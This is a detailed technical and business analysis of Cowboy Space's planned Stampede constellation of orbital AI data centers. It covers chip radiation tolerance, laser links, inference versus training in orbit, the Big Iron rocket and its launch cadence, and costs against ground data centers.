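Shielding blocks only some of the radiation. A centimeter of aluminum around five full-size racks would add about 0.7 tons, but a proton with an energy of 100 million electron volts can pass through more than three centimeters. Chipmakers also sell radiation-hardened processors, but Data Center Frontier points out that these usually lag well behind the fastest AI chips, so an operator who wants fewer faults has to accept less computing power.

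### How AI chips have done in tests

The most informative published test comes from Project Suncatcher, Google's study of AI computing in orbit. Google placed its Trillium tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip it designed, in a beam of 67-million-electron-volt protons. It reported in November 2025 that the high-bandwidth memory beside the processor was the most sensitive part. The memory began to behave irregularly after 2,000 rads, nearly three times the 750 rads Google expected a shielded chip to receive over a five-year mission. No chip failed permanently from accumulated dose, even at 15,000 rads, the most that Google gave any single chip.

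This is encouraging for Cowboy Space, because Rubin GPUs also depend on high-bandwidth memory. But Google based its expected dose on an orbit at about 650 kilometers. If a satellite near 1,000 kilometers received three times that dose behind the same shielding, its chips would reach 2,250 rads in five years, past the point where the memory in Google's test began to show irregularities. On this evidence, radiation looks manageable in the lower part of Stampede's band, but satellites in the upper part would need more shielding or memory that tolerates more radiation.

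A beam test also delivers years of radiation in a short time, without the repeated heating and cooling that a satellite goes through. Google plans to learn more from a test satellite carrying four TPUs. *Google's strangest data center experiment is finally leaving Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes heat as a bigger threat to that mission than radiation.

Starcloud, one of Cowboy Space's rivals, put an NVIDIA H100 data center GPU into orbit on a test satellite in November 2025, according to Bisnow's *Nvidia Launches Line Of Processors For AI Data Centers In Space*. The website Observatory Agent Phenomenology reports that the 60-kilogram satellite ran a large language model and trained a very small one, but gives no error rate. The flight showed that an unmodified type of AI chip can survive launch and do useful work in orbit. It is weaker evidence about Stampede because it tested a single GPU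 at around 325 kilometers, where a satellite encounters far fewer trapped protons than Stampede's would.

Older experiments suggest that storage drives may also be a weak point. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has sent ordinary servers to the space station since 2017. The processors in the first one worked for well over a year, but nine of its 20 solid-state drives failed. A Stampede satellite would need large amounts of storage for AI models and customers' data, and its GPUs would be of little use if they could not load the models.

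Cowboy Space has published much less about its tests than Google has. According to Yaffe's slides, the company has carried out "representative environmental and system level testing of GPUs in-house" and is working with chip partners on further hardening. A photograph shows computing hardware being tested with high-energy particles. The slides don't show which chip was tested, what dose it received, how many errors occurred or whether anything failed, so outsiders can't compare the tests with Google's.

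The company's first GPU satellite, due in 2027, should provide better evidence, especially if it flies near the altitudes planned for Stampede. But it will have been in orbit for less than two years when the first one-megawatt satellite is due to launch, which is too short to show that the hardware lasts five years.

### Five years without repair

Technicians in a data center on the ground routinely replace failed GPUs, cables and pumps, but nobody would do this for Stampede. When an ammonia pump failed on the space station in 2010, one of the two main cooling loops shut down, and astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace the pump. A Stampede satellite would have to carry spare pumps, as well as valves to shut off any section of radiator that a meteoroid had punctured.

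GPUs fail often enough on Earth for failures to matter in orbit. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced roughly 200 of them to the GPUs or their memory, equivalent to about 8% of the GPUs a year. If a Stampede satellite permanently lost GPUs at that rate, about 270 of its 792, or a third, would be gone after five years. The real loss could be smaller, because a restart fixes some faults and hardware tends to become more reliable after its first months. Radiation and repeated heating could make it larger.

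The company could launch each satellite with more GPUs than it can run at once. The spares would add mass and cost but use no power while switched off. The company could also let the number of working GPUs fall as the aging solar array produces less power. Neither approach helps when a shared part breaks. A failed network switch can cut off many GPUs, and a failure in the main power system, the cooling or the steering can disable the whole satellite.

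Data Center Frontier's *Comparing Space-Driven Data Center Strategies* observes that losing a one-megawatt Cowboy Space satellite would remove far more capacity than losing one of the 100,000 satellites, of about 100 kilowatts each, that the startup Orbital Compute proposes. In a fleet of thousands, one loss of either size would hardly matter. But if Cowboy Space begins commercial service with a single satellite, one failure would end that service. Insurers are not ready to cover much of this risk. Brokers and underwriters told Reuters in June that they lacked the operating data to model failures or to value AI hardware that depreciates so quickly.

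Chips also become outdated while they still work. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, reported in July that Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. If the first Stampede satellite launches with Vera Rubin chips in December 2028, that generation will have been available for more than two years at launch and more than seven by the end of the satellite's life. If computing per watt doubled every two years, new chips would by then do about 13 times as much work per watt.

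Cloud companies commonly write off their servers over five or six years, so a five-year life is not unusually short for an AI chip. An operator on the ground can put new chips in the same building and keep the power connection and much of the cooling system for decades, but replacing chips in orbit also means launching a new solar array, radiators and upper stage.

Cowboy Space has left its choice of chip open, so it could fit newer GPUs to each batch of satellites. This is only a partial remedy, because each new generation would need its own radiation tests and probably changes to the cold plates and power supplies. More thorough testing before launch would also make a chip older by the time it starts work.

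## Laser links for data, radio for control, and the work this suits

A Stampede customer's job would travel over fiber to a ground station, where a telescope would send it up to a satellite as pulses of infrared laser light. That satellite could run the job or pass it to another satellite by laser. The result would come down the same way, perhaps to a different station with clearer skies. According to Yaffe's June slides, lasers would also be the main way to control the satellites.

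### Aiming the beam and avoiding clouds

A laser beam spreads much less than a radio beam, so more of its power reaches the receiver, but it is much harder to aim. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, the paper behind Google's Project Suncatcher, that a beam from a telescope 10 centimeters wide would have a radius of only about 19 meters after 1,000 kilometers. Cowboy Space has built telescopes of 10 and 20 centimeters, according to Yaffe's slides, so its beams could be as narrow.

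A satellite directly overhead at 1,000 kilometers moves about 25 meters while its light travels to the ground, and another 25 meters before the station's own beam reaches it. The station therefore has to aim about 50 meters ahead of where the satellite appears to be, or the beam will miss.

Turbulent air also bends and breaks up the beam. The effect is worse for a beam sent up from the ground, because the distortion begins early and grows over the rest of the path. Ground stations can correct for much of it. *Demonstration of space development agency-compatible space-to-ground bi-directional optical links* (Lehec, Rabault and colleagues, 2026) reported a two-way link between a Kepler Communications satellite and a station with such a correction system.

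Correction systems can't get a laser beam through thick cloud, so the company will need several sites with unrelated weather. If each site were cloudy 30% of the time, three sites would all be cloudy at once 2.7% of the time, and five would all be cloudy at once for about 21 hours a year. Sites close together would help much less, since one storm could cover them all.

Even in clear weather, a satellite soon passes out of range. At an altitude of 700 kilometers, it stays more than 20 degrees above a site's horizon for at most seven minutes, or nine minutes at 1,000 kilometers. A site at the latitude of Los Angeles would be in contact with each satellite for a total of 13 to 21 minutes a day, mostly around dawn and dusk.

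This matters most at the start, because Cowboy Space says it can begin commercial service with one satellite. Ten widely spaced sites at that latitude would give that satellite two to three and a half hours of contact a day at best. The first customers would have to send their work in batches, unless another company's satellites relayed it. New Space Economy reports that the Technical Annex allows for laser links to other companies' systems, under separate authority.

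### How fast the links could be

Neither Yaffe's slides nor the public accounts of the application give a data rate for Stampede's lasers, but other organizations' tests give some idea of what is possible. NASA's TBIRD mission reached 200 gigabits per second (Gbps) between low Earth orbit and the ground in 2023. The Aerospace Information Research Institute's *China Hits 120 Gbps in Satellite-to-ground Laser Communications* (2026) reported a peak of 120 Gbps in January, up from 60 in 2025.

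The fastest recent results come from experiments on the ground. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, or NICT (2025), sent data through city air at 2,000 Gbps with terminals small enough for a satellite, but it planned speeds of only up to 10 Gbps for its satellite-to-ground test in 2026. Xinhua's *China's satellite networks gain new high-speed communication solution* (2026) reported another experiment at around 1,000 Gbps on 2 December, but the researchers have not yet put the equipment on a satellite.

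Stampede also has to send data up, and reported two-way speeds are lower. Janes reports that Terra-M, a ground station field-tested in May 2026, can send and receive at up to 10 Gbps. A Chinese test reached 1 Gbps in both directions with a satellite more than 40,000 kilometers away, according to Xinhua's *China achieves breakthrough in high-orbit satellite-ground laser communication* (2026).

A reasonable guess for the first Stampede satellites is 100 Gbps down and 10 Gbps up. With 13 minutes of contact a day, one site could then receive nearly 10 terabytes and send up about one. An AI model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, so sending one up would take about a full day's contact. It would therefore make sense for Cowboy Space to load its models before launch.

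### Links between satellites

Via Satellite reported that Stampede would "not use inter-satellite links", although the same article had earlier described the constellation as operating mainly through them. Yaffe's slides, dated a month later, list "optical intersatellite links". The sentence ruling out links comes from a passage about radio spectrum, so it probably meant that the satellites would not use radio to reach each other.

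These links would solve much of the contact problem. Eight satellites spaced evenly around one orbit at 700 kilometers would each have a clear line of sight to the next, about 5,400 kilometers away. SpaceX's Starlink lasers already carry about 100 Gbps over that distance, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. A job could then go up to whichever satellite was above a clear site and travel from satellite to satellite around the ring.

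If Cowboy Space divided its fleet between the two possible directions of travel, it would have two separate networks, connected only through the ground or another company's satellites. *AstraLLM* (2026), a study of how to serve AI models from such orbits, notes that satellites in the two opposing rings pass each other too quickly to establish laser links.

### Radio as a backup

Cowboy Space requested two radio bands, near 19 and 29 gigahertz, that are each 500 megahertz wide, but it would use channels of only 1 to 10 megahertz within them. A 10-megahertz channel might carry 30 megabits per second, which is plenty for commands and health reports. Sending a one-terabyte model at that rate would take 74 hours of continuous transmission, or nearly a year if the satellite could receive data only while passing over one ground site.

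Radio suits the times when a laser is hardest to use. Just after launch, operators may not know a satellite's position precisely, and the satellite may not yet be holding steady. Schedule S allows the radio antennas a pointing error of 0.1 degrees, which is about 90 times the angle by which Google's laser beam spreads to each side.

The company asked to use the bands on an unprotected, non-interference basis. It would have to avoid causing harmful interference to users with priority, including federal agencies, and would have no right to protection from interference they cause. The request is modest, and the light use of radio supports several of the waivers the company wants. But a satellite in trouble would depend on a link with no guaranteed protection. Narrow channels reduce this risk because the company could move to a quieter part of the band.

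Laser links don't require a spectrum license. Secure World Foundation warns in its *Comments on Cowboy Space's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026) that international spectrum coordination therefore doesn't completely cover systems that rely on lasers.

### Work that one satellite could do alone

The work that fits best is inference, or running a trained model to answer requests. Five racks of Vera Rubin GPUs, the payload the company described in October, would have about 100 terabytes of fast memory. Even one rack could hold many copies of a trillion-parameter model.

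Text also takes very little bandwidth. Language models produce tokens, which are words or parts of words averaging about four characters. If each of 792 GPUs produced 10,000 tokens a second, a generous assumption, the whole satellite would send down about 0.25 Gbps. Prompts, images and video would add to this, but a 10 Gbps link could carry a lot of them.

Keeping a model on one satellite avoids the problem of dividing its work among several, which smaller designs face. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) considers two ways for satellites with one rack each to divide the work. In one, some satellites read prompts and others write the answers. The satellites can be up to 1,000 kilometers apart if their links are fast enough, because they exchange data only once per request, though that exchange can be several gigabytes.

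The other method splits each layer of the model across satellites, so data has to travel between them and back at every layer for every token. With a 94-layer model and satellites 100 kilometers apart, the travel time of light alone would limit each user to about 16 tokens a second. Troch and colleagues found that this method needs satellites within about a kilometer of each other. A Stampede satellite could use either method internally by dividing the work among its five racks.

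The delay for users would depend on where they were. Yaffe promises "fixed latency" in the slides, which may be true between satellites in the same ring but not for people on the ground. For a dawn-dusk orbit at 650 kilometers, Troch and colleagues calculated a round trip of about 5 milliseconds for a user directly below the orbit. For a user 10,000 kilometers away, they calculated 80 milliseconds through a relay constellation or 150 through fiber and a ground station. As the Earth turns, most users would move between these extremes every day.

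Chatbot users would barely notice the delay. An AI agent that called software on the ground 50 times in a row could lose more than seven seconds, so it would be better to keep the tools it used most on the satellite too. Work that no one is waiting for, such as transcribing recordings or labeling a large archive of images, would suit Stampede better still. That work could also wait for a ground station with clear skies.

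### Why training a large model is harder

Training the largest models takes tens of megawatts, so it would need dozens of Stampede satellites working together. In the most common method, each group of GPUs processes different data and then shares its gradients, the corrections that the data implies for every parameter. All the groups have to combine their gradients before the next step begins. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, gives a formula that includes the time this takes:

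time = 2K(N − 1) / (N × B)

K is the size of the gradients, N is the number of satellites, and B is the speed of the link between them. For a trillion-parameter model with two bytes per gradient, K is 2 terabytes. The table shows the result for 50 satellites, which together have about 40,000 GPUs. The last row assumes 400 Gbps for each of a satellite's 792 GPUs, a common speed in ground clusters built with H100s.

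| Connection | Speed | Time to combine gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One commercial laser link | 100 Gbps | 5.2 minutes |
| Google's target for one link | 10,000 Gbps | 3.1 seconds |
| Ground data center network | 317,000 Gbps | 0.1 seconds |

A step in a large training run usually takes seconds to tens of seconds, so with one commercial link the GPUs would be idle most of the time. The ground network is about 3,000 times faster than that link and about 800 times faster than four of them combined.

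The network's layout adds to the problem. Van Berkel compared 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites in a flat grid, each linked to four neighbors. By his formulas, if every link had the same speed, the ground network could carry at least 45 times as much data between its two halves. He concluded that inference in orbit may be feasible, but that training the largest models there is unlikely to compete with training them on the ground.

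Methods such as DiLoCo avoid some of this by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing the changes. *A Link Budget for Learning* (2026) cites DiLoCo in its study of training across distant data centers. If Stampede's satellites shared changes every 500 steps, and each step took 10 seconds, a five-minute exchange would add only about 6% to the training time. Each satellite would have enough memory for its own copy. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less effective, especially with many copies.

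Radiation is another reason to prefer inference. In Google's proton tests, a chip running AI work made an undetected error about once for every 17 rads it received. At the 150 rads a year that Google expected in orbit, each chip would make about nine such errors a year. If Stampede's GPUs were equally sensitive, a training run on 40,000 of them would have about 40 undetected errors an hour. An error during inference would usually spoil at most one answer, but during training it could spread to every copy of the model. Google considered the rate probably acceptable for inference but said its effect on training needed more study.

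### Google's alternative: flying in formation

Project Suncatcher would deal with the bandwidth gap by keeping the satellites close together. Google's example has 81 of them within a kilometer of a central satellite, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. They would follow slightly different orbits with the same period, so the group would change shape twice per orbit but stay together. Small corrections would offset the pull of Earth's bulge.

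Short distances help because the power a telescope receives falls with the square of the distance. At 5,000 kilometers, a 5-watt laser delivers at most 1.6 microwatts to a 10-centimeter telescope, but the fast transceivers used in ground data centers need hundreds of microwatts. With enough power, one beam could carry 24 colors of light at 400 Gbps each, or 9,600 Gbps in total. At even shorter distances, several beams could run side by side. Google has reached 800 Gbps in each direction on a laboratory bench.

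Stampede could not copy this formation, because its satellites, at 132 meters by 73 meters, would be about as large as the gaps between Google's. But its satellites might not need to fly so close together. Google's calculations show that 24-color links would work at up to about 300 kilometers, a spacing that Stampede would reach with around 150 satellites in one orbit. If the full fleet were divided among 20 orbits at different altitudes, neighbors in each would be 45 kilometers apart. Cowboy Space has not said that it plans links this fast, and the first few satellites would be too far apart for them.

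### Customers in orbit and in the military

Some of Stampede's customers could be other satellites. Earth-observation satellites often collect more images than they can send down, and Data Center Frontier suggests that computers in orbit could detect wildfires or military activity in the images and transmit only the results. According to New Space Economy, NVIDIA's website links Cowboy Space's plans to this kind of image analysis and to autonomous spacecraft.

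Even here, Stampede would compete with processors on the imaging satellites themselves. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1 used an onboard processor to discard cloudy images. Because satellites can do simple filtering like this, Stampede would have to take on work that needs far more computing, such as running large models on images from many satellites. Those satellites would also need compatible laser terminals, or a relay that had them.

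The Defense Department funding that Cowboy Space cites in its application was for power beaming, not computing. New Space Economy suggests that armed forces might still pay for computing that doesn't depend on vulnerable ground sites, and narrow laser beams are harder to intercept than radio. But the service would need ground stations, which an enemy could attack, for any data that began or ended on Earth.

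## The rocket whose upper stage becomes the data center

Cowboy Space plans to launch Stampede on its own rocket, Big Iron, which it unveiled in Palo Alto on 26 October 2026. Big Iron's upper stage would stay in orbit and become the satellite, so each launch would add one megawatt of computing. On most rockets, the upper stage has no further use after it delivers a satellite.

### Why keep the upper stage

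The first stage of a two-stage rocket drops away after two or three minutes. The upper stage then accelerates to orbital speed, about 7.5 kilometers a second at an altitude of 700 kilometers. On the way up, the rocket sheds its fairing, a shell that protects the satellite from the air. In orbit, the satellite separates from the adapter that held it to the stage, and the launch company usually steers the empty stage back into the atmosphere.

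That empty stage takes up a good part of what the rocket can lift. The rocket equation shows why:

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Δv is the speed the stage gains, v is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its total mass when the engine starts and stops. m₁ includes everything that reaches orbit, so each kilogram of tank or engine takes the place of a kilogram of satellite. By outside estimates, Falcon 9's upper stage weighs around 4 tons empty, and SpaceX discards it on every flight.

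Cowboy Space says that designing the stage and the data center as one vehicle reduces redundant mass, according to SpaceNews' *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets*. The company has not published a figure, but a rough estimate is 3 to 4 tons, or 20 to 30% of a 15-ton satellite. Omitting the adapter for a satellite of that size would save a few hundred kilograms. An ordinary satellite's frame is perhaps 15% of its mass, so sharing the stage's structure could save about 2 tons. Using the skin as a radiator would save another 0.6 to 2 tons.

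Omitting the fairing is a less certain saving, because something still has to protect the folded wings and the computers during the ascent. If the stage's skin does this, it has to be carried all the way to orbit. A fairing is dropped early, so each kilogram of it reduces the payload by much less than a kilogram of skin does.

### What the design gives up

For five years, each satellite would carry the engine and tanks it had used to reach orbit. If the upper stage burns methane and liquid oxygen, as the first stage will, and its exhaust leaves at 3.6 kilometers a second, it would have to start its burn at 5.3 times its final weight to gain 6 kilometers a second. A 22-ton satellite would then need about 94 tons of propellant, enough to fill roughly 11 meters of a stage 3.7 meters wide. Those tanks would be empty in orbit, but the satellite would use extra propellant to move them and the engine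 whenever it corrected its orbit or avoided a collision.

Using ammonia as both propellant and coolant also creates a conflict. Ammonia expelled through the thrusters can no longer cool the chips, so the satellite would have to hold some in reserve until its computers shut down for good.

The upper stage could not return for another flight. Nexithon Technologies reports that the first stage will land, though in May Bhatt said only that the company would pursue reuse "where it makes economic sense". SpaceX wants to reuse both stages of Starship. It caught a Starship upper stage at the launch site for the first time on 14 November (Foust, 2026, *Rolling their own*), but it has not yet flown one twice. If SpaceX succeeds, it can spread the cost of an upper stage over many flights, while Cowboy Space would have to build a new one for every megawatt. But a stage that returns needs a heat shield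 and landing propellant, which reduce its payload.

The design also ties the satellite to one rocket. AST SpaceMobile, which is building satellites that connect directly to mobile phones, had been counting on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket but could still use Falcon 9 when New Glenn stopped flying. Cowboy Space could not switch rockets without designing a different satellite. Changing the computers could also affect the rocket, because heavier racks would alter its balance and how it vibrates in flight.

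### Earlier stages that stayed in use

Universe Magazine's *Cowboys chipped in for a rocket to launch AI into orbit* cites Explorer 1, the first American satellite, as a precedent. Explorer 1 was essentially the last stage of its rocket with scientific instruments inside, so the idea is as old as American spaceflight. But it provides little evidence about whether the idea would work at this size, because the satellite had a mass of 14 kilograms and its stage was a small solid-fuel motor with no pumps or cold liquids.

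NASA's Skylab space station is closer in size. NASA first planned to launch the main section as a fueled, working rocket stage and have astronauts turn the empty tank into living quarters. In 1969 it decided to fit out the stage on the ground and launch it without fuel on a larger rocket. Cowboy Space's task is easier in one way, because it would install the computers before launch and nobody would have to live in the tank. But as in NASA's original plan, the structure would have to work as a rocket stage before it could serve its second purpose, in this case as a data center.

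Since 2020, Rocket Lab has also flown satellites based on the small final stage of its Electron rocket, though these weigh a few hundred kilograms at most.

### How much the satellite would weigh

Big Iron's first stage would have nine "Clydesdale" engines, each producing 300,000 pounds of thrust, for a total of 2.7 million pounds. That is about 60% more than Falcon 9's thrust and 30% less than New Glenn's, which Scientific American's *Blue Origin's New Glenn Rocket Finally Takes Flight* gives as 3.8 million pounds. Big Iron would be 86 meters tall, compared with 70 meters for Falcon 9 and more than 120 for Starship.

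SatNews and Universe Magazine give 20 to 25 tons as the mass of each satellite, but SpaceNews gives it as the rocket's payload capacity. In October, Woodburn reported a lower capacity of more than 15,000 kilograms to sun-synchronous orbit.

These figures may all be compatible. Payload normally excludes the upper stage, so 15 tons of computers, wings and radiators on a stage with an empty mass of 5 to 10 tons would make a satellite of 20 to 25 tons. The May figure may also refer to a lower orbit that is easier to reach. Rockets commonly carry a quarter to a third less to sun-synchronous orbit, because they have to climb higher and get no boost from Earth's rotation. The company may also have reduced its target since May.

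One megawatt from a satellite of 20 to 25 tons is 40 to 50 watts per kilogram, or 67 if the whole satellite weighed only 15 tons. The International Space Station produces about 0.24 watts per kilogram, and a large geostationary communications satellite, at 20 kilowatts and 6 tons, produces about 3. Neither was designed mainly to produce power cheaply, so SpaceX's Starlink satellites are a fairer comparison. SpaceX doesn't publish their output, but the V2 Mini has about 105 square meters of solar array. If its cells are 22% efficient and 30% of their output is lost, it produces around 22 kilowatts. Depending on the version, it weighs 575 to 800 kilograms, which gives 28 to 38 watts per kilogram.

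Stampede's target is therefore only somewhat better than what SpaceX already achieves, but for a satellite with about 45 times as much power. The table gives a rough mass budget for such a satellite. The first column assumes typical current hardware, including radiators as heavy as the space station's. The second assumes much lighter equipment, a small battery, and chips that stop running during eclipses.

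| Part | Typical hardware | Much lighter hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Solar array | 10 t (100 W/kg) | 5 t (200 W/kg) |
| 1,000 m² of unfolding radiators | 14 t (14 kg/m²) | 4 t (4 kg/m²) |
| Five racks of GPUs | 7 t | 4 t |
| Empty upper stage with engine | 6 t | 6 t |
| Battery | 3.5 t | 0.3 t |
| Total | 40.5 t | 19.3 t |

The total in the second column leaves a little of the 20 to 25 tons for coolant, lasers, thrusters and their propellant. It would also fit within the October figure of 15 tons, but only if that figure excludes the stage. Cowboy Space would have to make almost every part much lighter, most importantly the radiators.

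### Eleven launches a day

At one satellite per launch, the full constellation would take 20,000 launches and put 400,000 to 500,000 tons into orbit. Replacing 4,000 satellites a year after that would take about 11 launches a day.

Launch providers worldwide made about 320 attempts to reach orbit in 2025. Falcon 9 made 165 of them, the most by any rocket in a year. Big Iron would have to fly 24 times as often as Falcon 9 did that year, and more than 12 times as often as all rockets combined.

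The company couldn't avoid this rate by building the constellation slowly. Each satellite lasts five years, so after that new satellites only replace old ones, and the number in operation can never exceed five times the annual launch rate.

| Launch rate | Launches per year | Largest fleet with a five-year life | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 12 | 60 | 60 MW |
| One a week | 52 | 260 | 260 MW |
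| Falcon 9 in 2025 | 165 | 825 | 825 MW |
| One a day | 365 | 1,825 | 1.8 GW |
| Eleven a day | 4,000 | 20,000 | 20 GW |

Even if Cowboy Space matched Falcon 9's record pace, it would reach only about 4% of the constellation it has asked to license. That would still be a substantial business, with 825 megawatts of computing, and it is a better guide to what success might look like in the 2030s than the full 20,000 data centers.

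Nexithon Technologies reports that Cowboy Space wants to fly several times a day from sites called Trailheads, with about four pads each. SpaceX has launched Falcon 9 twice from the same pad in a little over two days. If Cowboy Space could launch from each pad every two days, it would need 22 pads, or five or six Trailheads. Direct launches are possible only around dawn and dusk, so a site couldn't spread them across the day, and a problem one morning could delay several.

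Production would have to grow just as much. Without reuse, 4,000 launches a year would consume 36,000 first-stage engines. If each first stage flew 20 times, the company would need only 200 new first stages a year, with a total of 1,800 engines. It would still have to build 11 upper stages a day, each with its own solar wings, radiators and computers.

### Why Cowboy Space wants its own rocket

Bhatt negotiated with several launch companies before deciding to build a rocket. According to Universe Magazine, he found none that could offer enough capacity at a competitive price, and he expected most rocket companies to put their own payloads first.

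Launch supply had tightened by late 2026. Foust reports that SpaceX is phasing out Falcon 9, first for rideshare missions, which carry many customers' satellites together, and soon for all commercial missions. Many in the industry expect SpaceX to use Starship mainly for its own satellites. New Glenn has not flown since an explosion on its launch pad in May, and Blue Origin now expects it to return early in 2027. United Launch Alliance's Vulcan failed in mid-November on its first mission in nine months.

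Bhatt's diagnosis looks sound, but a new rocket won't add to launch supply until it flies. In the June slides, Yaffe warned that the company's long-term business is "heavily dependent" on its rocket, and that failure would leave it relying on other providers with limited capacity and unfavorable prices.

Like Cowboy Space, AST SpaceMobile has decided to build its own rocket. In November it announced Blacklift, which would lift up to 20 tons to low Earth orbit and could begin flying in 2028. To save time, it is buying engines from Firefly Aerospace and licensing their design in a deal worth $1.3 billion, including $250 million for the first three rockets' engines. Foust thinks both companies may be underestimating the task. Cowboy Space, which is developing its own engine, has raised $365 million, less than a third of the value of the Firefly deal.

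Cowboy Space also hopes to sell launches. Under a program called Big Iron Express, customers could fly their own payloads on the upper stage and draw up to one megawatt of power from it. Woodburn reports that Yaffe considers launch capacity scarce, "if available at all", but acknowledges that government customers want to see a finished rocket.

### What has flown and what comes next

The company's first scheduled test, a power-beaming mission planned for October 2026, launched on time. On 1 October, a Falcon 9 carried the Reason-1 satellite into orbit from California, along with more than 100 other payloads (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX’s rideshare launch kicks off milestone mission for Starfish Space’s first Otter*). In late October, Reason-1 had not yet tried to beam power to the ground. Yaffe expected the first attempt within a few weeks and told Woodburn that testing had shown "zero red flags".

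Cowboy Space built Reason-1 with the satellite manufacturer Apex, and Bhatt called it "a subscale technology demonstrator". Meeting the launch date is a good sign for such a small company, but the mission does not test any part of the rocket.

Reason-2, the GPU mission, is due in 2027. It would run computing jobs for commercial and government customers, including an effort by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to process weather data in orbit. The launch date has become less precise. The company told SpaceNews in May that it was aiming for early 2027 and told the FCC in June that it was aiming for the first half of the year, while the October reports give only the year. In May, *Cowboy Space raises $275 million to launch AI data centers* (Howell, 2026) described the second mission as a cluster of satellites that would also test laser communications. Reason-2 will need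 a ride on another company's rocket, so the end of Falcon 9's rideshare flights could affect it.

A team of about 30 people built a Clydesdale combustion chamber and tested it at NASA's Stennis Space Center in October. They did this in 90 days, and Yaffe said the company was "almost a year ahead of schedule". The propellants burn in this chamber, but a complete engine also needs pumps that force in hundreds of kilograms of propellant a second, and valves and controls that start and stop it safely.

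For the larger test, planned for summer 2027, the company will try to fire an engine for as long as a flight would require. If it keeps to that date, it will have about 17 months to build and test both stages before Big Iron's first flight, which Nexithon Technologies puts in December 2028. The company also needs a launch site, and in June Yaffe listed securing a pad and starting construction among the goals for the next 12 months.

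Blue Origin took much longer to get from an engine test to a flight. It first fired its BE-4, a larger methane engine, in October 2017, and the engine first flew on Vulcan in January 2024, more than six years later.

### How long other new rockets took

| Rocket | Public announcement | First reached orbit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 | September 2005 | June 2010 | 4.7 years |
| Vulcan | April 2015 | January 2024 | 8.7 years |
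| New Glenn | September 2016 | January 2025 | 8.3 years |
| Zhuque-3 | late 2023 | December 2025 | about 2 years |
| Big Iron | May 2026 | December 2028 (planned) | 2.6 years |

The American companies in the table all began with more experience than Cowboy Space has. SpaceX was already developing the smaller Falcon 1 and its engine when it announced Falcon 9. United Launch Alliance had flown large rockets for years before announcing Vulcan. Scientific American noted that New Glenn flew more than four years later than planned, even though Blue Origin had been landing and reusing a smaller suborbital rocket since 2015.

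Stoke Space is a closer match because it is a startup. Contrary Research's *Stoke Space* reports that the company received a grant in May 2020 to develop upper-stage engines. Its Nova rocket is now due to fly in early 2027 (Dinner, 2026, *Stoke Space raises $1 billion for fully reusable rockets*), which would be almost seven years after the grant. Nova lifts 3 tons in its fully reusable form, and Stoke plans a later version that could lift 15 tons to low Earth orbit. Nova's design is harder than Cowboy Space's in one respect, because Stoke wants to recover the upper stage.

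Zhuque-3, built by the Chinese company LandSpace, is the best evidence that Cowboy Space's schedule is possible. Like Cowboy Space's Big Iron, it is a stainless-steel rocket with nine methane engines on its first stage. It reached orbit about two years after LandSpace announced it, although the first stage crashed while trying to land. But LandSpace had already put a smaller methane rocket into orbit, and Zhuque-3 used an improved version of that rocket's engine. Cowboy Space has not yet fired a complete engine. Big Iron would reach orbit in early 2031 if it took as long as Falcon 9, and in late 2034 if it took as long as New Glenn.

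## Cost and speed compared with data centers on the ground

Cowboy Space has not published what a Stampede satellite, a launch or an hour of computing would cost. The disclosure at the end of Yaffe's June slides mentions "illustrative cost and margin economics", but the slides contain none. Bhatt says the design puts the company on a path to matching the cost of data centers on the ground. Nexithon Technologies reports that the company has pointed to around 2031 as the date for this.

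The slides present speed as the main advantage. They list the time to operation as "years" for a data center on the ground and "weeks" for one in orbit. Workers would fit GPUs to an upper stage on an assembly line, launch it and switch it on, without having to buy land or wait for a grid connection.

### How long a grid connection takes

Cowboy Space says large data centers in some US markets wait five to seven years for a grid connection. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a cost study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the same range for US projects and about seven years for Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else. Dominion Energy, the main utility there, said in 2024 that sites needing over 100 megawatts could wait up to seven years. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects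 of advanced AI, gives a wait of five years for many US regions.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also found a wait of about five years, but for power plants that began operating in 2023, not for data centers. The two delays are connected, because a utility can't promise power it doesn't have. Nishball and colleagues estimate that spare capacity on the main US grids fell from 70 gigawatts in 2021 to 18 in 2025 and will run out in 2027. The company describes the problem accurately, and the waits are unlikely to shorten soon.

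The estimate of "weeks" is less convincing, because it covers only the time after the company has a factory, a launch pad and a working rocket. The first satellite is due 31 months after the FCC application. Matching the 50-megawatt site in Yaffe's slides would then require 50 launches, which would take about a year at one a week or more than four years at one a month. However, each satellite could start earning money as soon as it was working.

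### What developers on the ground do instead

Many developers now generate their own power, usually with gas turbines or engines. The AI company xAI did this to open its Memphis data center in 122 days. Nishball and colleagues estimate that on-site generation supplied less than 7% of new AI data center capacity in 2025 and will supply half by 2028. They estimate that such a site costs $15 million to $20 million per megawatt, compared with $12 million to $15 million for one on the grid. Other developers convert bitcoin mines, which already have grid connections. Those conversions should provide about 5 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

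These options have limits too. Turbine makers have backlogs of several years, and air pollution permits can be slow. Forethought cites an estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of US projects by mid-2025.

Still, if a customer can avoid the queue by paying $3 million to $5 million more per megawatt on the ground, it has little reason to pay a much larger premium for a satellite. Nishball and colleagues also conclude that chip production now limits AI computing more than power does. Stampede would need the same scarce chips as data centers on the ground.

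### One megawatt for five years

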